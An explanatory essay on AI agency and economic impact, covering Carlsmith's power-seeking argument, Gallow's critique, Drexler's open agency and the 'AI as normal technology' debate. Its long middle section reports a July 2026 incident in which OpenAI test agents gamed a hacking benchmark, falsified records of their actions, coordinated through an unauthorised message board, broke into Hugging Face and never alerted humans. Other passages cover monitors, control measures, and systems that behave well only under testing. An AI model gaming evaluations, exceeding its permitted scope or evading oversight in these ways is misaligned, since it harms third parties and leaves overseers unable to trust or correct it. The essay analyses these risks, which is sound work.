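The "autonomous AI worker" is the AI in Ide and Talamàs's model. It pursues tasks that a firm assigns and asks a solver for help if it gets stuck. Sytsma says little about how his agents behave, so their ratings are based on the assumption that they can replace people in any job.

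These models give a reason to expect autonomy and economic impact to be correlated. If AI is capable and computing power is plentiful, letting the AI work without a person raises output. But this result follows from the models' assumptions, and nobody has yet measured the correlation in a real economy. The effect could also be small if agents are scarce or unproductive.

The link also covers only part of agency. The agents in these models produce what firms want, and none forms its own end goals. An AI system that did would have more agency, but it might produce less for its owners if it used computing power for goals they did not share.

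## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days on projects nobody had assigned them, including a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents planned, cooperated and worked around obstacles on a large scale, but the documented damage was small.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

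Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

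Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the program would check. They therefore began several large projects to make their cheating look legitimate, such as altering the programs they were supposed to attack and falsifying records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work on 11 July.

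Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its network. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls the break-in an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

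### Why the agents attacked

Most of the agents seem to have wanted to find out how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, and that this was the main motive for about 60. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

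OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the second motive more, and describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how it was scored. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and joined hoping to find something useful.

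The figures on motives are rough. The records were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them and did not check the results in detail. They noticed that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report.

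### Applying the agency questions

OpenAI set the goal of retrieving the flag by using a particular flaw. The agents added subgoals of their own, such as deceiving the scorer and gaining access to other companies' computers. Some also worked for the benefit of the group. Agents near the end of their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and at least one with a large budget left agreed to do the same. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

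This is close to forming a new end goal, but there are other explanations. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and believes the unauthorised communication developed from this training. A better test would be to tell an agent that its flag was sure to pass. If it kept working for the group instead of submitting the flag, helping the group would look more like an end goal.

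The agents chose nearly all the steps. A few became coordinators, and one sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The agents agreed on signals for pausing and vetoing an action, and some signed their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. They did not always cooperate well, and OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking its work.

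Many agents ran for several days without human direction. Each was limited to one task, but the group continued after individual runs ended because agents passed on their notes first. For example, the agent that started the message board gave its research to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

The agents went so far mainly because they could not complete some tasks in the permitted way and looked for another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

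Most of the agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others accepted some limits. For example, when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

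| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| The group on the message board | Medium | High | High | High |

A single agent gets the same ratings as the level 5 research assistant, because the ratings measure how an agent behaves regardless of whether it has permission. The assistant's user had agreed to let it work around obstacles, whereas ExploitGym's instructions ruled out other approaches.

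### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a group of research computers, which the company then had to rebuild. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

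The break-in was a serious breach for two companies, but its effects were tiny compared with those of electricity or nuclear weapons. Nothing documented about it changed an industry or the military balance. An advanced AI system can therefore show notable agency while having only a modest impact.

The damage might have been worse. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but don't know what. The agents also had little use for most of what they reached, because they were looking for information about a test. Agents that attacked a hospital or a power grid with the same persistence could have done far more harm.

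Agency also contributed to the damage. If the agents had given up on impossible tasks, they would have had no reason to look for help, and if they had worked alone, each would have had to rediscover the techniques itself. The incident fits the claim by Shavit and colleagues that agenticness multiplies impact, although a single case cannot show how strong the effect usually is.

### Consequences for OpenAI

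On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and locked the research model away. It also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that this run restarted two days later. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to AFP (September 2026).

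The incident contributed to these delays, but OpenAI was also responding to Astra's hacking abilities. The incident also led OpenAI to require an automated monitor to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for a way around it.

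Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it.

### Agency or misconfiguration?

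A less dramatic reading is that OpenAI gave powerful software a badly set objective and failed to contain it. The company had set impossible tasks and given the agents no safe way to give up. It had also trained the research model to be persistent and had not turned on the monitors it used elsewhere. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

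Fortune (2026) argued in late July that the models were just completing a task and may not have considered what they did cheating. The article quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A commenter on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. The investigator considers the incident a "major warning shot".

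According to the August reports, many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of scope or unethical, which contradicts part of Fortune's account. The absence of malice is not evidence against agency, because an agent can do harm while pursuing a dull goal that someone else gave it.

The misconfiguration reading is less able to explain the agents' mistake about the scoring. Software that only exploited a badly set objective would have submitted the flag and received full marks. The agents instead spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. An observer could have predicted this from what the agents wanted and believed, but not from the real scoring rule alone. By Dennett's test, that is good evidence that they were pursuing a goal. The automatic missile launcher's mistakes, by contrast, can be predicted from its rule.

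Habit could still explain some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. An agent might probe any system it encounters because probing has worked before. Habit is a weaker explanation for the planning and division of labour, since the agents adapted these to a situation that was largely new.

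The two readings are partly compatible. The configuration explains why the attack started and why nobody stopped it, while agency explains how the agents carried it out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. The readings still differ on how much of the behaviour would reappear if OpenAI fixed the configuration.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, which suggests that much of this behavior depends on them. However, the model might keep the same disposition and act on it only when its instructions are weaker. Testing it with many different instructions would help distinguish these possibilities.

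Other evidence suggests the problem was wider than one hacking test. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked documents, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Neither task was about hacking, but both were impossible as set. The impossibility of the tasks would be a less convincing explanation if agents behaved similarly on tasks that were difficult but possible.

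The most direct experiment would give the research model the same tasks with a clear option to report that they are impossible. If it used the option, the earlier lack of one would explain much of the attack. If it still attacked other systems, the cause would lie more in the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done anything worse under different conditions. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation. Wijk and colleagues also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

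### Who people hold responsible

People's judgements of responsibility also depend on how much an AI system decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published in March 2026, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado had about 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

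| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants' ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. In the third version, the AI sought money to gain influence over society, yet participants blamed it no more than when it was following a harmless request.

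Autonomy may not explain the whole change, because the user asks for a crime in the first version and for something innocent in the second. That difference alone would make the user seem less guilty, but it is less likely to explain why ratings of the AI also rose.

In further experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants rated a person who hacked on an AI's instructions as more of a cause than they had rated an AI that hacked on a person's instructions. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants also rated the developer as a major cause. This lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

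The second version most resembles the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI set an authorised goal and the agents chose unauthorised means. But OpenAI was both the user and the developer, and it had switched off safeguards and missed warnings. The user is less to blame in all three versions, so the ratings probably understate how much responsibility people would assign to OpenAI.

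## Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sought access to other computers mainly because it might help them pass a test. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers whether far more capable systems might seek power over people for a similar reason. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a 5% chance that by 2070 this would cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

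### Three properties

The argument concerns AI systems that combine three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be good at everything.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
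- Strategic awareness: the model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo plans its moves but models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning either, unless it chose the text to promote some objective.

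This kind of agency is fairly undemanding. A system can qualify as a planner even if a user supplies its goals, it works only when given a task, and it can only answer questions. The definition mainly concerns one of the four agency questions, which is who chooses the steps.

### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith does not sort the premises by agency and impact, so the last column is an interpretation.

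| Premise | Probability | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | Agency and capability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Agency |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Agency |
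| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Agency and impact |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Mainly impact |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Impact |

Premise 2 depends on agency because companies might be able to automate the same work without systems that plan. Carlsmith gives that possibility a 20% probability. He warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

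Premise 3 is about faulty objectives rather than incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, but one that steals from its owner may be very competent and have the wrong objective. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any possible situation. He gives the premise a probability of only 40% because it covers only the situations a system actually meets, which developers can influence by limiting the system's abilities and monitoring it.

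A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith thinks that smaller failures would probably come first and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond, but he doubts that all of them would be careful enough.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises exactly. The figure is very rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

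In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% would raise the original product to only 9.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

### Changing one agency premise

Suppose that systems without agentic planning can do almost everything that companies want, and the probability of strong incentives falls from 80% to 20%. The product of the premises' probabilities then falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. The real fall might be larger, because the premises are connected. Carlsmith notes that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

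Dividing the probability of any other premise by four would also give 1.3%, so the arithmetic doesn't make the incentives more important than the other premises. Agency is central because Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power as a means to something else, which requires planning. If nobody ever built systems that plan, his estimate would be zero. People could still cause a disaster with AI, but his estimate excludes such disasters.

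### Passive hazards and adversaries

Carlsmith contrasts passive damage, such as radioactive contamination, with a system that works against attempts to stop it. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to escape the clean-up.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system runs an electricity grid that serves two towns. A fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B could suffer badly, but the operators can remove the system and repair it. A system with the same faulty objective would become an adversary if it resisted removal, or hacked into other computers to improve its service to town A.

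Ordinary safety calculations can underestimate the risk from an adversary. If a chemical plant has three independent barriers and each fails 1% of the time, all three will fail together about one time in a million. An adversary can make this more likely by looking for a weakness that the barriers share, such as a common password, or by acting while one of them is under repair.

Tests also become less reliable, because a system with strategic awareness, unlike an aeroplane, might behave well until the test is over. Carlsmith cites a simple precedent from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from reproducing faster and faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to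 use their faster methods only some of the time, so some got through.

Ofria's organisms didn't plan anything, which shows that the line between passive and adversarial is not sharp. Viruses also fall between the two, since they spread and adapt without understanding what people are doing to stop them. But the organisms and viruses evolved each trick through trial and error, whereas a planner could work out how to defeat a safeguard before encountering it.

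### Whether most goals favour seeking power

Carlsmith expects power-seeking because power helps with almost any objective, an idea called instrumental convergence. His example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize ramps and lock them away so that the seekers couldn't use them.

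The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used instrumental convergence to argue that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests that argument with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that her desires are random. Each possible way the world could turn out, *W*, gets a value *D*(*W*), which is independent of the others and has the same expected size. Sia then picks the action *A* with the highest expected utility,

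Σ *P*ᴬ(*W*) × *D*(*W*),

where *P*ᴬ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*.

Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two actions. So if Sia can only seize a power station or leave it alone, there is a 50% chance that she prefers to leave it alone. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of *A* has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ *P*ᴬ(*W*)²). This is σ for an action with one certain result, but only about 0.32σ for an action with ten equally likely results, because good and bad results tend to cancel out. The certain action is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several options.

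Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

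The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one, she will probably wait on the first day, since there is only a 10% chance that the first prize is her favourite. But having more choices is not the same as having power or staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette gives Sia the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans start with roulette, so she is more likely to choose it if her desires are random.

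Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim. A bias can make an action more likely than any alternative without making it likely overall. Some goals also leave no time for gaining power. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

Carlsmith and Gallow disagree most clearly about the drawbacks of seeking power. Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help with many goals, but few people try to become billionaires because the effort and risk are too great. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system that could gain power that easily might do so for almost any goal. Gallow's reply to arguments of this kind is that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can assume the drawbacks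 are small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

Random desires are also a poor model of real AI systems, because developers train them for particular tasks. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. Training could make power-seeking more common than random desires would, since companies and armies often want help with goals that power helps achieve. It could also make power-seeking less common, because developers can penalise it when they see it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes, much as Gallow does, that the argument needs more specific assumptions about the agents, including how developers build them. Researchers could look for evidence in the behaviour of real systems, although current tests of goal-directedness mostly use goals that researchers assign.

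*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, finding a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea. It points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be a serious worry. It leaves open whether an agent that sought power for itself would also try to take power from others, as premise 5 requires.

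Gallow's analysis weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default more than it weakens Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith gives 40% to premise 3 and about 5% to the whole argument, so his estimate could hold even if most possible goals don't lead to disaster. He still needs some reason to expect power-seeking from the goals that training actually produces, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't provide one.

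### Drexler's open agency model

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that very capable AI has to be an agent. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes an "open agency", which divides a large project among many systems and keeps people in charge of the whole.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent and possibly secret | Several models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them |
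| Actions | The agent carries out its own plan | Separate systems take small steps within a budget and a schedule |
| Control | People face one powerful system | Independent monitors report problems, and people revise the plan |

In drug development, for example, one group of models might propose research programmes and another might look for flaws in them. People would choose a programme and assign its parts to systems, each with a deadline. Most proposals would go unused. Drexler argues that this approach suits large projects better than a single agent does, because such projects already need many skills and clear accountability. He accepts single agents for narrow tasks such as driving.

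An open agency separates roles but doesn't limit ability, so each system in it could be extremely capable. If companies could get the results they wanted this way, premise 2 would be less likely to be true. Drexler supported the proposal by observing that language models were not agents and only produced outputs in response to prompts. That described the products of the time better than it describes today's tool-using agents.

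The parts might still act as an agent together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with separate systems that propose plans, predict earnings, check that the plans are legal and divide them into tasks. None of these systems is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they plan how to do it. People could perform some of the steps as a check, though Carlsmith expects pressure to replace those people as the other steps get faster. An open agency therefore reduces agency only if the people in it have enough time and authority to reject a plan.

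### When people supply the agency

A catastrophe might not require an AI system to have goals or make plans, because people can do both. Suppose an intelligence service has a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but never plans beyond its current task. Officers choose the targets, break the campaign into tasks and decide when to hide. The service could gain as much power as the systems in Carlsmith's argument, even though its AI system lacks two of his three properties.

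Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was an early and much smaller example. It spread and did its damage without an operator, but its makers had planned the attack.

One could reply that the officers and the system form a single agent, so agency is still necessary. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but agency that comes from people calls for different precautions. Police can investigate the officers, courts can punish them, and one of them may report the others. They can also direct only a limited number of systems at once. But this kind of catastrophe doesn't require technology as advanced, so it could become possible sooner.

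| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking system | Medium | High | High | High |
| Open agency, apart from its people | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Capable tool that people direct | Low | Medium | Low | Low |

The power-seeking system rates only medium on goals because its end goal comes from training, even if the developers didn't intend it. The system adds goals of its own, such as getting more computing power. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a system that chooses its own values.

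### Risks that remain when agency is low

Misuse is the most direct of these risks. A capable tool could help someone attack a water supply or design a pathogen even if it had no goals of its own. Developers can limit who has access, but software is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon.

Machines can also cause accidents without planning to. Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people intervene. This is more reassuring about the electricity grid than about an automatic missile launcher, which could start a nuclear war after an earthquake before anyone had time to intervene.

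The third risk is that a small group could use AI to take and keep control of a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did the same jobs could remove that check, and the more reliably they obeyed, the more useful they would be to a dictator. Making AI systems less independent could therefore reduce the risk that Carlsmith describes while increasing this one.

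## The dispute over AI as a normal technology

Carlsmith worries that people could permanently lose control of AI systems that plan. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. The essay's critics disagree with it about both how large AI's effects will be and how much AI will decide for itself.

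### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count even technologies that transform society, such as electricity and the internet, as normal, and they expect AI's effects to be profound too. But they deny that people should treat AI as a powerful agent, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's impact will take decades, because it depends on steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adapt to them. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. A law firm that wants to use AI needs a reliable product, trained staff and a policy on who checks the results.

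In World Bank slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites figures indicating that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%, which matches the slide's estimate.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which calls their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes the view harder to test, because if people lost control of AI, a defender could say that people had not followed the advice.

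### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For a single AI system, power is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors mainly because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

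An AI system that designed better drugs than any chemist still couldn't make or sell them until somebody gave it a laboratory, money and legal permission. Its capability could keep rising while its power stayed the same, and people would decide when to increase its power. If this is right, a very capable system is not automatically dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most real tasks. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, replies that evolution had no reason to perfect human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes the tools people use, so biology does not set its limit. A fair test would therefore have to let the human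 forecasters use software too. A clear win for AI would be evidence about its capability, but not about whether it has goals of its own.

### Methods of control

One extreme way to keep an AI system from doing harm is to train it to behave well and then trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is too brittle. The other extreme is to have a person approve everything the system does. They expect this to fail too, because the person will start approving requests without reading them, or the company will lose customers to a less careful competitor.

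They prefer methods between these extremes, many of which come from safety engineering and computer security. Applied to an AI agent that buys supplies for a hospital, they might include:

- Least privilege: the agent can reach the ordering system but not patients' records.
- Monitoring: software alerts a manager when an order looks unusual.
- Circuit breakers: purchases stop automatically if spending passes a daily limit.
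- Fail-safes: if the agent breaks down, the hospital returns to a standard list of orders.
- Audits: inspectors check the agent's record before launch and from time to time afterwards.

None of these methods requires the agent to have good goals. The September 2025 guide said that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. Narayanan expects that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. He compares this shift to the Industrial Revolution, which also changed what people mean by work.

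Competition is a problem for this prediction too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to end human approval of every step, so they need to explain why it wouldn't also end audits and spending limits. One possible answer is that these take less time. Anthropic's automated monitor, for example, screens its research agents' actions without waiting for a person, but somebody still has to decide that such safeguards are worth paying for.

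### The case against extraordinary government intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this view for the economy but not for safety. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

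They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. A statute that banned the release of an AI model because criminals might use it would have the first two marks. The same ban imposed by a president's emergency order would have all three. The more marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

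The main policy that "AI as Normal Technology" opposes is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the paper estimates that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to keep adding controls, perhaps including a licence for every new model.

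Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. When worms began to spread through the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and released fixes faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

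A critic could answer that Narayanan and Kapoor compare a flawed version of nonproliferation with an ideal version of resilience. They admit that the American government has invested too little in resilience and is poor at the coordination it requires. They also accept that restricting access for a few months can give defenders time to prepare, so the two approaches can work together.

The essay barely discusses agency. It deals with misuse, in which a person supplies the goal. An attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Many of the essay's remedies would still help if an AI system attacked without orders, because neither people nor AI systems can exploit a flaw once it is repaired. However, punishing criminals does not deter a system that no criminal is directing.

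### Agents and tools

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI differs from earlier inventions in having agency. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", in contrast to the atomic bomb, which a human decided to drop on Hiroshima. According to The News' *When AI decides* (2026), he compared AI at Davos in January 2026 to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

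The comparison with the knife is more useful than the remark about decisions, because even a thermostat turning on the boiler or an automatic missile launcher makes a decision of sorts. A knife that chose between cutting salad and committing murder would be choosing its own purpose. Most present AI systems don't do that, since people still supply their end goals, but they increasingly choose the means, including some that are crimes.

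Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that Harari is mistaken. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. She sees AI as an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes. She also rejects calling AI a "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners with comparable moral responsibility.

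Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Margaryan's standard resembles the traditional philosophical one, which requires an agent to have reasons of its own, while Harari's requires only that a system make choices, so both could be right about the same system. Margaryan also has a practical reason not to call a machine an agent, since doing so can draw attention away from the people who design and control it. But calling it a tool doesn't ensure that it will follow instructions, and a safety engineer would have to take the same precautions whichever word is used.

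The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the narrower claim that the danger lies in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. AlphaFold has intelligence in one field but lacks autonomy and generality. A driverless car has some autonomy but can only drive. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether. Autonomy is part of agency, while generality and intelligence are closer to capability, so Aguirre's warning is about agency and capability rising together.

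He also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who would gain power. They expect AI to extend what people can do, but he says in the title of his later essay, announced by Keep the Future Human, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". For example, a manager who lets a very capable system run her department may get better results at first, but lose the knowledge and staff she would need to take back control.

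### Three separate disagreements

| | How large and fast is the impact? | How much agency will AI have? | Can people limit it and keep the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Very large, over decades | Little that people can't control | Yes, by ordinary engineering and policy |
| Harari | Unlike any earlier invention | Already enough to be an agent | Not his main subject |
| Aguirre | Could replace people | A great deal, on the present course | Yes, if developers don't build certain systems |
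| Margaryan | Not her main subject | None at present | Yes, by treating AI as a tool |

**The size and speed of the impact.** Thompson says that economic growth, unemployment and wages have so far looked as one would expect with a normal general-purpose technology. By contrast, Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype* reports that Brianna Rosen, a technology policy researcher at Oxford, thinks comparisons with the Industrial Revolution give false comfort because AI is spreading faster and more widely.

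Alexander's main argument for fast change is that AI could improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, so a better design can't remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was far off. Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26% of its AI research makes that judgement look less certain. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but its two case studies are too few to settle the question.

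Other critics focus on the size of the change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay has significant flaws and fails to acknowledge how much superintelligent AI might change. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* observes that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and asks what they will do when machines replace mental work too. In this scenario, managers might defer to AI on most decisions because it has a reputation for being right, even if it has no goals of its own.

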